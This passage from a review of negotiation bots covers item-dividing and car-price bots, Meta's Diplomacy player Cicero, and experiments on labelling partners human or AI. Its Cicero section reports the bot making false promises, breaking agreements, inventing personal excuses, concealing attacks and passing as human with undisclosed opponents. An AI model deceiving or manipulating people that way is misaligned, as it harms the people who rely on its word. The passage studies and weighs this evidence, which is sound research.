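Facebook's researchers had only an impression of what participants noticed, whereas He and colleagues collected ratings. They also randomly paired some workers with each other, so the ratings include a human baseline. In the item game, the rule-guided bot got 4.2, which is closer to the 4.6 that real people got than to a perfect 5. He and colleagues report significance tests between bots but none between bots and people.

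The weakness is the question, "Do you think your partner demonstrated reasonable human behavior?", because "reasonable" can also be read as asking about conduct. In the item game, the nine bots' ratings rise with their agreement rates (a correlation of about 0.8), so participants may have marked down partners who wouldn't settle. On Craigslist the correlation is only about 0.2, and wording seems to have mattered more, since all three reward-trained bots that wrote word by word scored below 2. The study has no ratings of human partners who bargained just as stubbornly, which would help separate these influences.

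He and colleagues do not say what they told workers about their chat partners. In an earlier experiment by the same group, *Learning Symmetric Collaborative Dialogue Agents with Dynamic Knowledge Graph Embeddings* (2017), workers did not know whether they were chatting with a person or a bot. The code for both experiments is part of the same chat framework, Stanford NLP's *CoCoA (Collaborative Communicating Agents)* (2016), so the 2018 workers probably didn't know either, though a closing question about "human behavior" may have made some of them wonder whether their partner was a bot.

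The earlier experiment, in which two partners searched for a mutual friend, also shows that ratings depend on who gives them. People who had chatted with a partner judged how human it seemed largely by whether it was coherent and whether the task succeeded. They rated people 4.1 and a simple rule-based bot 3.5. People who only read the conversations often relied on informal touches such as "hiya", and they rated people 4.1 and the same bot 4.0.

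### Practice against a partner who refuses

In *Be Selfish, But Wisely*, Chawla, Wu and colleagues (2023) returned to Facebook's item-dividing game and focused on the agreeable practice partner. In one example, the imitation model accepted a split that gave it 0 points out of 10.

The researchers trained six bots, varying the reward and the practice partner. A selfish bot's reward was its own points. A fair bot's reward fell as the gap between the two sides grew:

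reward = x − 0.75 × |x − y|

where x is the bot's score and y is its partner's. An 8–4 split is worth 5 to a fair bot and a 6–6 split is worth 6. The practice partner was the imitation model, a selfish bot or a fair bot. If a practice session reached 20 messages without a deal, both sides got zero. A selfish partner holds out often enough to make this happen, so a bot that never concedes to it learns that refusing has a cost.

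Each bot then bargained with about 100 people, for 583 sessions in all.

| Reward | Practice partner | Bot's overall score | Person's overall score | No deal | Bot's score in agreed deals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selfish | Imitation model | 5.58 | 4.70 | 19.8% | 6.96 |
| Selfish | Fair bot | 5.20 | 4.59 | 24.4% | 6.88 |
| Selfish | Selfish bot | 5.90 | 6.18 | 9.7% | 6.54 |
| Fair | Imitation model | 5.99 | 5.72 | 5.2% | 6.32 |
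| Fair | Fair bot | 6.04 | 5.87 | 6.0% | 6.43 |
| Fair | Selfish bot | 5.80 | 5.59 | 5.2% | 6.12 |

Training the selfish bot against a selfish partner instead of the imitation model halved its failures. The people who faced it gained about 1.5 points. The bot was rewarded for its own points, but it gained only 0.3, which is not a detectable difference (95 percent interval roughly −0.6 to +1.3). Chawla and colleagues call this version superior, and it did produce the most points for the two sides together, but they found no significant differences among the six bots' own scores.

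They also credit this bot with finding creative solutions that help both sides. In their main example, the person valued only the book, at 10 points, while the bot valued the ball at 5 and each of three hats at 1. The person took the book and one hat, and the bot took the rest, for 7 points. The deal is good for both but not Pareto optimal, because the hat was worth nothing to the person and would have given the bot an eighth point.

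The scores also depend on manual corrections. In nearly 30 percent of sessions, the bot entered a final deal that did not match the person's entry. Under Facebook's rules, both sides would have scored zero. Chawla and colleagues instead read the conversations to work out what the two had agreed, and discarded the few unclear cases. Their method is better for studying how the bots bargain, but a bot that agrees to one split and records another has not secured its deal. Counting every mismatch as a failure could lower the agreement rate across all six bots from 88 percent to around 60. It might also change the ranking, but the researchers do not report the mismatches for each bot.

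The study provides no evidence about whether the bots pass for human. Participants rated how satisfied they were and how much they liked their opponent, but not how human it seemed. The fair bots did better on both ratings. The paper does not mention whether participants knew their opponent was a bot. The researchers report that they first tried Mechanical Turk, which Facebook and Stanford had both relied on, but switched to another site because of severe problems with data quality.

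### Ratings from people who knew

Shea and Yu (2024), in *A Fairness-Driven Method for Learning Human-Compatible Negotiation Strategies*, asked participants about negotiating skill and human-likeness. They used a business-school exercise about a used car. The seller can get $12,500 from a dealer and the buyer can get another car for $13,500, so the zone of possible agreement is $1,000 wide. The bot played the seller and aimed for the price that maximizes the smaller of the two surpluses, which here is $13,000, with $500 for each side.

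The bot did not know the buyer's limit and had to estimate the range from the offers so far. At each turn, the language model GPT-3.5 suggested five plausible moves, and a search looked ahead from each. A small network that Shea and Yu had trained through self-play estimated how good the resulting positions were. GPT-3.5 then put the chosen offer into words. The comparison was GPT-4, a stronger model, prompted to sell for more than $12,500.

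The researchers recruited thirty people in person, who bargained with both sellers. The survey included the question "How good of a negotiator is the bot?", so participants knew by then, if not before, that they were rating a bot. None of them rated a human seller.

| Seller | Average price | Average surplus | Skill rating | Human-likeness rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fairness bot | $13,032 | $532 | 4.10 | 3.93 |
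| GPT-4 | $12,702 | $202 | 3.97 | 3.97 |

Shea and Yu write that their method improved negotiation quality. It clearly produced more even deals, but the 0.13 difference in skill rating could easily be chance with 30 people. The fairness bot kept more than twice as much surplus as GPT-4, yet the participants, who were the buyers, rated the two about equally skilled. Their ratings were a poor guide to what each seller earned, perhaps because they saw a seller who gave them a bargain as a good negotiator.

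The human-likeness ratings were also nearly equal, but participants' comments suggest different reasons for them. Participants complained that the fairness bot repeated its sentence structures and talking points, and said that GPT-4 offered less resistance than a person would. A single human-likeness rating can't show whether a bot sounds artificial or bargains unlike a person.

The prices also leave out some failures. Shea and Yu removed sessions in which either seller went below its limit or a person walked away from a profitable deal. They considered those refusals, which occurred only with GPT-4, irrational or the result of misunderstandings. Yet people's refusal of profitable deals had ruined the overall scores of Facebook's bots. The results therefore describe only agreed deals. Even among these, the average gap between the two sides' surpluses was $300 with people and $120 when GPT-4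 played the buyer.

### Prompted negotiators since then

Chawla and colleagues had to retrain a bot to change its personality. With a prompted model, researchers can ask for a different personality in the prompt. *Personality engineering with AI agents* proposes setting numerical targets, such as 50 out of 100 for both warmth and dominance. It also finds mixed evidence on whether people respond to an AI negotiator as they would to a person.

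More convenient bots have not always bargained better. In *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* (2025), purpose-built statistical agents captured more surplus than either people or agents based on GPT-4o. Two later, smaller models, GPT-4.1-mini and GPT-4o-mini, showed the same soft selling that Shea and Yu saw in GPT-4. *LLM Rationalis?* (2025) reports that they tended to settle near $225,000, the seller's minimum, whether they were buying or selling, while people settled near the midpoint, $230,000.

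Tests against other models can still reward behavior that people would reject. In *LLM Agents for Bargaining with Utility-based Feedback* (2025), a GPT-4o-mini buyer offered $350, received a counteroffer of $375, and responded by lowering its bid. The seller, also a language model, still made a deal. The researchers expect that such moves would stall negotiations with a human seller. Some newer studies include people, but not always as negotiators. For *MERIT Feedback Elicits Better Bargaining in LLM Negotiators* (2026), participants compared pairs of finished dialogues and did not have to accept or refuse any offers themselves.

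## Cicero, the Diplomacy player, 2022

The bots described so far bargained with one partner at a time over a deal that bound both sides. In the board game Diplomacy, players negotiate with six rivals and may break any promise they make. Cicero, a bot built by Facebook's parent company Meta, played in an online Diplomacy league in 2022 without its opponents knowing it was a bot, and outscored most of them. In *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy*, Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues attribute this result to a combination of planning and conversation. Other researchers have since disputed how much the conversation contributed and how honest it was.

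Diplomacy's seven players each command a European power in the years before the First World War and compete for 34 supply centers. Each turn, players negotiate in private one-to-one conversations, then all submit their orders simultaneously. Equally strong forces block each other, so a player usually has to persuade a neighbor to support an attack in order to advance. Anyone who gains 18 centers wins outright. If nobody did, Cicero's league games ended after the game year 1908, and each player's share of the score was proportional to the square of their number of centers. A player with 12 centers whose rivals held 8, 6, 5 and 3 would get 144/278, or 52 percent, compared with 14.3 percent for an equal share.

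### From the board to a message

The designers had records of 125,261 games from webDiplomacy.net, with 12.9 million messages. Imitating the players in these games would not by itself have made Cicero play to win, so imitation was only one part of a longer procedure. Cicero revised its plans whenever it sent or received a message.

Cicero began by predicting everyone's moves with an imitation model, which estimated from the board and the conversations how likely a person was to choose each move. Such a model is easy to mislead. In one position from the *Supplementary Materials for Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy* (2022), it gave England a 94 percent chance of sending an army to Norway. Then Russia thanked England for agreeing to go to Belgium, though England had never agreed, and the model gave Belgium 85 percent. In human games, thanks usually follow a real agreement, as "I agree"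 did in the dialogues that Facebook's bots learned from.

Cicero corrected these estimates by assuming that players also want a good score. In simplified form, it used this rule:

probability of a move ∝ h × exp(Q / λ)

Here h is the imitation model's probability for the move, Q is the player's expected score from it, from 0 to 1, and λ sets how strongly the player sticks to human habits. Suppose people in some position attack 20 percent of the time and otherwise hold, and attacking raises the expected score by 0.02. The predicted chance of an attack is then 23 percent with λ at 0.1 and 65 percent with λ at 0.01. Cicero mixed six basic values of λ between 0.001 and 0.3, because it was unknown how calculating each opponent was.

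The expected scores came from a value model, a network that estimates how a position will turn out for each player. It learned through self-play, without any conversations. Unrestricted self-play had made Facebook's bots drift away from English, and in Diplomacy it had produced moves that human allies did not expect, so the designers penalized play that strayed too far from human play. Cicero then chose the move of its own that maximized

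expected score + 0.003 × log h

The second term favors moves that fit the conversation, including moves Cicero has promised, but it is weak. Suppose that after a certain conversation, people would be a tenth as likely to attack as to hold. Cicero would still attack if attacking added more than 0.7 percentage points to its expected score.

Cicero paired its chosen move with one for the player it was writing to, picking whichever of that player's likely moves would help Cicero most. A language model then wrote a message to match this set of planned moves, called an intent. The model had learned to do so from human messages, which the designers had labeled automatically with the moves that each one implied. To make the labels reliable, they trained the labeling model without the 5 percent of turns in which players had most likely lied. They found these turns by estimating how likely a complaint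 such as "you lied to me last turn" was to follow.

An illustration in the paper shows how Cicero, playing England, writes different messages to France from the same position depending on its intent. When it plans to take Belgium with French help, it writes "Mind supporting Edi - Bel?", a request to support its move from Edinburgh to Belgium. When it plans to help France into Belgium instead, it writes "Let me know if you want me to support you to Bel".

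Cicero ran its candidate messages through several filters before sending one. Sixteen classifiers screened for nonsense and together rejected 53 percent of candidates in the league games. Another filter removed messages that made Cicero's planned move seem less likely. A value filter estimated how each message would change the recipient's moves and removed those that would hurt Cicero's position most, such as messages announcing an attack.

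In 126 situations, two expert players rated unfiltered messages from Cicero's language model, a version of it without intents, and a plain language model that saw only the conversation.

| Version | Consistent with the board | Consistent with the plan | Notably high quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain language model | 62% | 76% | 21% |
| With the game state | 84% | 83% | 29% |
| With game state and intents | 87% | 93% | 37% |

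The intents improved the match between words and plans most, raising it from 105 to 117 of the 126 messages. The raters had co-written the paper and chosen situations they found interesting, but they did not know which version had produced each message.

### Forty games against people

Between August 19 and October 13, 2022, Cicero played 40 league games with five-minute negotiation periods and sent 5,277 messages, about 132 per game. It averaged 25.8 percent of the score, which Bakhtin and colleagues describe as more than double the 12.4 percent average of its 82 human opponents. This is correct but slightly exaggerates Cicero's lead, because the scores in each game add up to 100 and every point Cicero gains lowers the average of the other six players. Cicero's score was 1.8 times an equal one-seventh share.

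Cicero ranks tenth among all 83 players in the supplementary materials, though six of the nine above it had played only one game. It came fourth among the 46 who played more than once, which puts it in the top 10 percent, and second among the 19 who played at least five games. The player in first place averaged 35.1 percent over 11 games. Cicero also won an eight-game tournament with 21 participants.

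These averages cover every game, including the ones Cicero lost, and are good evidence that it could get what its designers wanted from human opponents.

### What the players noticed

The site tells its users that it takes part in AI research and that some game modes include bots. Nobody told Cicero's opponents that their game included a bot, and they could not see each other's usernames during play. The designers wanted to test whether Cicero could pass as human, and they expected people to treat a known bot differently. In an earlier experiment without messages, several players had tried to identify the bot so they could attack it. After the league games, the designers told all the players about the bot and asked for consent to publish the conversations.

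Bakhtin and colleagues report that no message sent during a game indicated that a player believed they were facing an AI. After a game, one player wrote in the chat that one of Cicero's accounts might be a bot. This did not lead other players in the league to detect Cicero. The Decoder's summary that Cicero played "unrecognized as a bot" omits this player's suspicion.

This is still only an absence of detection, although it comes from more people and much longer conversations than Facebook's test. *More Victories, Less Cooperation* (Wongkamjan, Gu and colleagues, 2024) states that Meta's team asked players afterwards whether any opponent was a computer, but neither the Cicero paper nor its supplement reports such a question. Players' silence is also hard to interpret, because a player who suspects a bot may prefer to exploit it quietly, as the players in the earlier experiment tried to do.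 There is also no count of how often league players suspect real people of being bots.

Cicero made mistakes that might have given it away. In one test game, it asked Italy to move to Venice and later objected to the move. Bakhtin and colleagues think such errors raised little suspicion because players were short of time and people make similar mistakes.

### Talk or tactics

Cicero could win concessions through conversation. In an example on Meta's project page, Cicero, playing Germany, asks France to return Munich and leave Holland alone. France wants Liverpool in return, and a promise that Cicero will not attack London. Cicero accepts, and France agrees to withdraw. But Meta chose this example, and a player with strong moves and poor conversation might also have won most of Cicero's points. Meta had already built such a player, Diplodocus, which reached expert level in the version of the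 game without messages.

The supplementary materials compare the orders Cicero gave in the league with those it would have given at the start of each turn, before any messages had been sent that turn. Cicero and another player coordinated, meaning that one supported a move the other really made, 2.1 times per game with the early orders and 2.6 times with the final ones. The rate for human players was 3.5. Conversation therefore improved Cicero's coordination by about a quarter, but the rate remained well below that of humans. The early orders could draw on conversations from previous turns, so the full effect of conversation may be larger. It is unknown how many points the better coordination earned.

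In simulated games, the benefit of exchanging messages varied with the opponents. Against six imitation bots, Cicero scored 32.0 percent, while a version that neither sent nor read messages scored 10.8. Against six copies of Cicero, the silent version scored 10.5 percent, only about 4 points below an equal share. The imitation bots were easy to exploit. When Cicero sent them about four times as many messages, its score rose to 50.4 percent, and removing the intents or the nonsense filters did not lower its score. The designers explain that people who exchange many friendly messages usually cooperate, so a bot that imitates people cooperates with anyone who writes a lot. As with Facebook's bots, success against an imitation model is weak evidence of success with people.

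Wongkamjan and colleagues ran 180 games in which seven copies of Cicero played each other. In each game, three copies could send messages and four could not. The three used normal English in a third of the games, sent only messages about moves in another third, and sent random messages from old human games in the rest. Copies that sent messages about moves did best, gaining 0.2 more supply centers than those that sent random messages, with a 95 percent interval from −0.5 to 0.9. By comparison, copies playing France gained 2.8 more supply centers than those playing Russia.

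The researchers conclude that tactics drive Cicero's performance. That seems right for games between bots, but people may respond to a message in ways that copies of Cicero do not. A better test would have people play against Cicero with and without its full range of messages. Wongkamjan and colleagues propose five to ten such games as future work.

### Games with players who expected a bot

The same researchers also ran 24 games with people. They recruited players on Diplomacy forums and paid at least $70 for a game of about three hours, with ten minutes of talk per turn. Each game had two to four human players, and copies of Cicero took the other seats. The players knew a computer was taking part and guessed whether each opponent was human. Players entered their planned moves before each conversation and marked which messages they considered lies.

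Cicero won 20 of the 24 games. It held 99 of the 168 seats, so it would have won about 14 if all players had been equally strong. It also averaged more supply centers at the end of the game than people did when playing the same power. This was true for all seven powers, and its lead ranged from 4.1 against 3.9 as Italy to 7.9 against 1.0 as Austria.

Wongkamjan and colleagues say that players could reliably, though not perfectly, identify the bot. They measured this with the F-score, which combines the share of "bot" guesses that are right with the share of bots that players find, and has a maximum of 1. The average rose from 0.58 after the first turn to 0.81 at the end, or 0.77 for people playing against Cicero for the first time.

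These scores are weaker evidence than they seem, because most opponents were bots. Judging by the seat numbers, copies of Cicero made up 63 to 68 percent of the opponents a person faced. By the usual formula, someone who called every opponent a bot would get an F-score between 0.78 and 0.81, and someone who guessed by tossing a coin about 0.57. The rise from 0.58 to 0.81 could therefore mean that players learned to tell bots from people, or only that they became more willing to answer "bot". Knowing how often they mistook people for bots would separate these explanations, but the F-score does not show this. Only 12 of 42 survey responses agreed with the statement "I am able to identify all AIs". The researchers' conclusion that Cicero can no longer pass for human once people know such bots exist may be true, but it needs stronger support.

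The planned moves let Wongkamjan and colleagues measure persuasion. They counted a suggestion as successful if a player adopted it and had not already planned to. People and Cicero made suggestions in about 8 percent of their messages. Suggestions to people succeeded 21.1 percent of the time when they came from other people and 10.9 percent when they came from Cicero. In USC Viterbi's *Deception, Persuasion, and AI* (2024), Jonathan May, one of the researchers, said that Cicero is good because it "knows what moves to make" but that it struggles to be convincing.

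Part of this gap may come from the setup, since people can treat a partner differently just because they believe it is an AI. Players marked 5.3 percent of their messages to Cicero as lies and 2.0 percent of their messages to other people. Cicero may have been more persuasive in the 2022 league, where opponents had no particular reason to distrust it.

### The dispute over Cicero's honesty

Bakhtin and colleagues write that they controlled Cicero's dialogue "to be largely honest and helpful to its speaking partners". Cicero based every message on the move it planned to make that turn. Markus Zijlstra, an expert player who helped develop Cicero, says in *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) that honesty makes strategic sense because each lie makes other players less likely to believe the next one.

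This kind of honesty still allows concealment. Zijlstra recalls that when Cicero planned a move that a partner would dislike, it often stopped writing to that partner, because the filters rejected every honest message as harmful. The paper's illustration of intents also shows an omission. Cicero, playing England, sends Russia the same message under two different plans, asking whether Russia minds an army in Norway. Both plans move an army to Norway, but only one also sends a fleet against Russia.

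Park, Goldstein and colleagues (2023), in *AI Deception*, went further and called Cicero "an expert liar". They searched the published game transcripts and found cases that the paper had not reported:

- As France, Cicero agreed with Germany to invade the North Sea. It then told England that it would defend England if anyone invaded there, and reported to Germany that England believed it.
- Also as France, it agreed with England to keep an area free of troops, then proposed to Germany that they attack England.
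- As Austria, it attacked Russia despite a non-aggression agreement. When Russia asked why, it answered that it had expected Russia to attack first.
- After a technical failure took it offline for ten minutes, a player asked where it had been. Cicero replied that it was on the phone with its girlfriend.

The intents did not control most of these statements. Cicero planned only the current turn's moves. A model that imitated people filled in the intents for later turns, so a promise about next year reflected what a person might promise. Statements about the past, or about Cicero itself, were not based on any plan.

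The North Sea case is the hardest for the designers to explain. Park and colleagues call it premeditated because Cicero made its promise to England only after planning the invasion with Germany. The order of events rules out a simple change of mind, but it doesn't show that Cicero planned the deception as a whole. Bakhtin and colleagues say that Cicero modeled only how a message would affect the current turn's moves, not how it would affect a relationship over time. Its conversations with different players also ran on separate machines. People often write promises to defend an ally against a hypothetical attack, and the language model could have produced this one without any scheme against England.

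Even so, the promise may have been connected to Cicero's objective. The value filter compared messages by their effect on the recipient's moves, and a reassurance that kept England from strengthening its defenses would have scored well. If the filter removed more honest messages, Cicero sent the false one partly because it was useful. But the designers set the filter to act in only about 15 percent of cases, so it may not have affected this message.

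The broken agreements are better evidence of goal-directedness. Cicero kept an agreement while doing so offered a good expected score and broke it when another move offered more, as its rule for choosing moves implies. This contradicts Lewis's public statement, quoted by Park and colleagues, that Cicero would "never intentionally backstab", although it does not make the original promise a lie. Zijlstra also describes Cicero stabbing players in the back.

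The girlfriend story is false, and Park and colleagues suggest that it may have helped Cicero by making it seem human. But it is little evidence that Cicero was pursuing a goal, because the language model had learned from people who explain their absences. The designers knew that it invented details of a personal life, and had blocked about 100 words and phrases, including "timezone" and "internet", to limit this.

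Zijlstra describes a similar but more useful falsehood. After going silent and making an unwelcome move, Cicero often apologized for not seeing the partner's message in time. Partners often forgave it and kept cooperating. Zijlstra presumes that Cicero learned this from people, who tend to say it after a silence. The excuse served Cicero's objective very well, but an imitation model with no objective could also have produced it.

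How often Cicero deceived people is less clear. Park and colleagues give examples but no rate. Wongkamjan and colleagues built a detector that compares the moves players promise with the moves they make. It flagged 0.76 percent of Cicero's messages to people as broken commitments, and 1.5 percent of people's messages to each other. Only about half of the flagged messages were real broken commitments, and the detector cannot recognize a false offer of alliance, so it would miss some of the most serious deceptions. Players, however, marked 14.4 percent of Cicero's messages as lies, and 7.1 percent of those from people. But they were poor judges, and correctly identified only five lies among 2,276 messages from other people.

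The disagreement is partly about definitions. Park and colleagues define deception as systematically causing false beliefs in pursuit of some outcome other than the truth, whether or not the system has beliefs or goals of its own. *Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI* (2026) likewise classifies Cicero as deceptive because of what it led other players to accept, whatever its designers intended. That classification is reasonable by this standard, but the paper is too generous to the designers when it adds that deception was not an anticipated outcome. They may not have expected false promises, but they built the value filter partly to keep Cicero from revealing its attacks to the victims.

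### Language models since Cicero

Cicero needed a specialized planner because the language models of 2022 could not choose good moves. In *DipLLM*, Xu, Chai and colleagues (2025) trained a language model to choose moves itself, one unit at a time. The model outperformed Cicero after training on 1.5 percent as much data. This result applies only to choosing moves, not to negotiation.

General-purpose language models did worse at first. In *SPIN-Bench* (2025), only o1-preview, o1 and GPT-4o, all OpenAI models from 2024, could finish a minimal single-player version of the game. A human player won it in eight game years. Months later, *Democratizing Diplomacy* (2025) tested 16 language models on the full game with negotiation, and even models with 24 billion parameters, small by current standards, could play through to a win. Selected models played France in 20 games each against the same set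 of opponents. The scoring rewards survival, supply centers and early victory, so it measures how well models play against those opponents, not whether people would trust them or recognize them as bots.

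## Games in which the label human or AI was varied

The Diplomacy games with Cicero suggest that some of an undetected bot's success may come from people treating it as a person. The label effect is the change in how people treat a partner when the only difference is whether they are told it is human or AI.

A crossed design separates the effect of the label from the effect of the partner's behavior. Comparing a disclosed bot with a real person mixes the two, because the bot and the person also behave differently. In a crossed design, some participants face a person and others a bot, and within each group the researchers tell about half that the partner is human and the rest that it is a bot. The label effect is the difference in results between the two labels for the same partner, while any difference between the two partners under the same label comes from how they behave. The drawback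 is that the researchers must lie to about half of the participants.

### An algorithm that sends messages

One such experiment used a bot running S++, an algorithm for games played over many rounds. In *Cooperating with machines*, Crandall, Oudah and colleagues (2018) had already tested S++ and an improved version, S#, on people who did not know what they were playing against.

One of their games was the prisoner's dilemma, in which two players choose at the same time whether to cooperate or defect. In a typical version, both get 3 points if both cooperate and 1 point if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other gets nothing. Defecting always scores more in a single round, but two players who keep cooperating score three times as much as two who keep defecting.

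S++ picks from a set of ready-made strategies. Some of them propose an arrangement and punish a partner who departs from it, and another learns the partner's habits and responds to them. To choose, S++ keeps an aspiration level, which is the average payoff per round that it treats as achievable, and considers only strategies that could reach it. After following one strategy for m rounds, it adjusts the level:

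new aspiration = λᵐ × old aspiration + (1 − λᵐ) × average payoff in those m rounds

Here λ is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how slowly the aspiration level moves. If λᵐ is 0.9 and the last few rounds brought 1 point each, an aspiration level of 3 falls to 2.8. S++ is therefore goal-directed in a limited sense. It changes its behavior when its payoffs fall short of the aspiration level, but it does not seek higher payoffs when they meet that level.

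Crandall and colleagues compared 25 algorithms in simulations, and only S++ performed near the top on all six measures. It did much worse with people. Across four games, S++ and its human partners both cooperated in fewer than 30 percent of rounds, though pairs of people also had trouble cooperating.

S# adds cheap talk, meaning non-binding messages that don't directly affect payoffs. Before each round, both players could send messages from a fixed list, which had 19 entries according to the preprint, *Cooperating with Machines* (Crandall, Oudah and colleagues, 2017). S# based its messages on the strategy it was following, so it usually did what it had announced. It also favored strategies that fitted its partner's latest proposal.

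In the final study, 66 volunteers played three games against each other and against S#. Messages doubled the rate of mutual cooperation, both between two people and between a person and S#. Two copies of S# cooperated more than either of those pairings, largely because people often broke their word or abandoned a cooperative pattern that was working.

Participants also judged whether their partner was human, and Crandall and colleagues detected no difference in how often they judged S# and real people to be human. This is better evidence than the silence of Facebook's or Cicero's partners, but 66 participants are too few to rule out a moderate difference. A fixed list of messages also removes nearly everything that might give a machine away in free conversation. Only the choice of message remained as a clue, and S# sent more threats and hateful messages and less praise than people did.

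None of S#'s partners knew whether it was a human or an AI. The study therefore shows that S# could match people at winning cooperation, but not whether it would have done so if its partners had known it was an AI.

### Four combinations of partner and label

Ishowo-Oloko, Bonnefon and colleagues (2019), in *Behavioural evidence for a transparency–efficiency tradeoff in human–machine cooperation*, tested this with the crossed design. Their 698 participants, all from Mechanical Turk, played at least 50 rounds of the prisoner's dilemma with a person or with S++, and could not send messages. Participants cooperated in 46 percent of rounds with S++ and 41 percent with people. The label "bot" lowered cooperation by about ten percentage points. If it did so equally for both kinds of partner, these figures imply roughly the following rates:

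| Actual partner | Label "human" | Label "bot" |
|---|---|---|
| Person | 46% (170 participants) | 36% (180 participants) |
| S++ | 51% (160 participants) | 41% (188 participants) |

When S++ was labeled human, it drew about 5 points more cooperation than a real person did. When participants knew it was an AI, it drew about 5 points less than a person they knew to be human.

That advantage grew as the game went on. Cooperation between people declined, while S++ kept its partners' cooperation steady by rewarding it, forgiving occasional lapses and punishing long defection. By the end, even the disclosed bot matched people, because people were cooperating so much less with each other.

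The label did not detectably change participants' first move. It mattered from the second round, when they were responding to the partner's earlier behavior. After the same opening move by the partner, participants' odds of cooperating were about 1.6 times as high if the partner was labeled human. People seem to have reacted differently to identical behavior rather than simply starting out hostile to machines.

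Part of the ten points comes from the bot's own reaction. Participants defected more when they knew S++ was a bot, which lowered its aspiration level further and made it less likely to try for mutual cooperation. A label can therefore change how an adaptive bot plays as well as how people play against it.

Ishowo-Oloko and colleagues tried to remove the penalty without deceiving anyone. They told another 190 participants that their partner was a bot and that, according to the data, people do better if they treat it like a human. These participants behaved much like those who had not received the advice.

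The experiment has two weaknesses as a guide to bargaining. It measured how often people cooperated, not how much the bot earned, though the two are related. The researchers also excluded participants who could not recall the label, but some who recalled it may not have believed it. If so, the effect on those who did believe it was probably larger than ten points.

### People bargaining under a false label

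Godazgar, Mutzner and Yasseri (2026), in *The cost of being seen as AI in group bargaining*, measured the effect of the label in actual bargaining, with 2,234 participants and money at stake. All the players were people, but each saw their two opponents labelled Human or AI. Players never saw their own label, so it could not directly affect how they bargained.

Groups of three divided 12 points in each of ten rounds. Players could communicate only by moving around a grid on which each cell stood for one division of the points. A deal took effect once at least two players had stayed on the same cell for ten seconds, so two players could leave the third with nothing. Each point was worth £0.255 at the start of a round and lost value steadily, reaching zero after two minutes. One randomly chosen round determined each player's bonus.

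In groups with both labels, players labeled AI earned an average of £0.725 per round, about 18 percent less than the £0.879 earned by players labeled Human. A statistical model estimated the gap at £0.150, with a 95 percent interval of £0.112 to £0.188. The averages varied with the makeup of the group.

| Labels in the group | Earnings of "Human" players | Earnings of "AI" players |
|---|---|---|
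| Three Human | £0.805 | – |
| Two Human, one AI | £0.882 | £0.659 |
| One Human, two AI | £0.873 | £0.756 |
| Three AI | – | £0.768 |

The label mostly shifted money between players. The three players in a group together earned about £2.42 per round, whether all were shown as Human or one was shown as AI. The 18 percent gap therefore partly reflects a gain for players labelled Human, as well as a loss for those labelled AI.

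The more useful comparison for a bot that joins two people is between a lone "AI" player and a player in an all-Human group. The first earned £0.659 and the second £0.805, also an 18 percent loss. Godazgar and colleagues had not planned this comparison, but their model gives nearly the same difference, £0.147, with an interval from £0.097 to £0.196.

#### Worse terms and fewer deals

The disadvantage of the AI label began with the opening offer. When players shown as Human faced one opponent of each label, they first offered 3.33 points to the "Human" and 2.39 to the "AI". Players shown as AI, who did not know it, made similar first offers of 3.23 to the "Human" and 2.58 to the "AI".

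Players shown as AI also ended up in fewer deals, 83.5 percent of rounds compared with 88.2 percent, and earned less from the deals that included them, £0.873 compared with £0.996. Godazgar and colleagues split the total gap between these two causes:

- **Exclusion:** the difference in inclusion (0.047) times the average payoff when included (£0.935) is £0.044, or 29 percent of the gap.
- **Terms:** the difference in payoff when included (£0.123) times the average inclusion rate (0.859) is £0.106, or 71 percent of the gap.

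Counting only how often each player got a deal would therefore miss most of the penalty. In an earlier experiment on the same game by Baranski and colleagues, by contrast, women earned less than men mainly because the other players left them out.

The gap was about £0.117 even in deals that all three players accepted. In two-player deals, people kept 5.37 points with an "AI" partner and 5.26 with a "Human" one, a difference that chance could explain. The worse terms therefore do not seem to come mainly from people singling out an "AI" and taking more from it in a two-player deal.

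Choice of partner did depend on the label. When players shown as Human faced one opponent of each kind and made a two-player deal, they chose the other "Human" 62.9 percent of the time. For players shown as AI, the figure was 52.8 percent, which is compatible with no preference. The makeup of the groups may explain the difference. Two "Human" players in a group can each prefer the other over the "AI", so their preferences reinforce each other, while a lone "Human" has no other "Human" to prefer. This would also help explain why the payoff gap was nearly twice as large when most of the group was labelled Human.

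#### Acting for a person

Half of the groups read that the AI players were autonomous agents trained on human play. The other half read that some players might have delegated their decisions to such an agent, so a worse deal for the AI would also be a worse deal for a person. Godazgar and colleagues expected the delegate description to shrink the penalty. The penalty was £0.160 for autonomous agents and £0.148 for delegates, and the model's estimate of the change was close to zero. The data narrowly failed a test meant to rule out even a small effect, so a small effect remains possible. But a negotiating agent seems unlikely to escape the penalty by mentioning the person it represents.

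#### What could explain the penalty

People may offer an AI less because they expect it to accept less, or because they think it deserves less. Godazgar and colleagues note that their experiment could not separate these motives. The difference matters for a real bot, which could correct a mistaken expectation by refusing low offers. Some evidence suggests that this might not work. The players labelled AI were people who bargained like people from the start, and ten rounds with them did not clearly reduce the gap. However, those players may have accepted poor terms because the other two players could otherwise leave them out.

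The researchers also note that the game was stylized, that all participants came from one online pool in the United States, and that real AI agents may bargain differently from people. About a third of the 3,249 people who joined a group are missing from the results, mostly because they dropped out, and it is unclear whether the share missing differed by label. The deception seems to have been a smaller problem, since only 9.2 percent said afterwards that they had doubted whether the "AI" players were AI.

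### Smaller effects and no effect

In older experiments, people were generally less generous to machines than to humans. *A systematic review and meta-analysis of psychological and behavioural responses* (Zhou, Corbett and colleagues, 2026) combined studies in which people dealt with a human or an artificial partner that performed equally well. People behaved less prosocially towards the artificial partners, but trusted them about as much and did about as well on the task. The researchers searched for studies in February 2024, so their findings mostly describe reactions to machines much less capable than current ones.

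In at least one recent experiment, the label made no detectable difference. Mutzner, Yasseri and Rauhut (2026), in *Bounded Normative Equivalence in Human-AI Cooperation*, grouped three people with a bot and told them that the fourth player was either human or AI. In each of ten rounds, every player received 100 tokens and decided how many to put into a shared pot, which grew by half before the four divided it equally. Players got back only 0.375 of each token they contributed, so keeping it paid better unless contributing led others to give more. The 236 participants contributed an estimated 0.4 tokens less under the AI label, and the data rule out a change of more than 5 tokens in either direction.

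This null result is quite precise, but much of it can be explained by the game's design. Participants saw only the group's total, not what each player contributed. The bot contributed everything in some groups, nothing in others, and the previous average in the rest, yet these differences had no detectable effect on what people gave. When people can't see what each player does, they have little reason to care whether one of them is a bot. In bargaining, by contrast, people can respond directly to the partner who made the offer.

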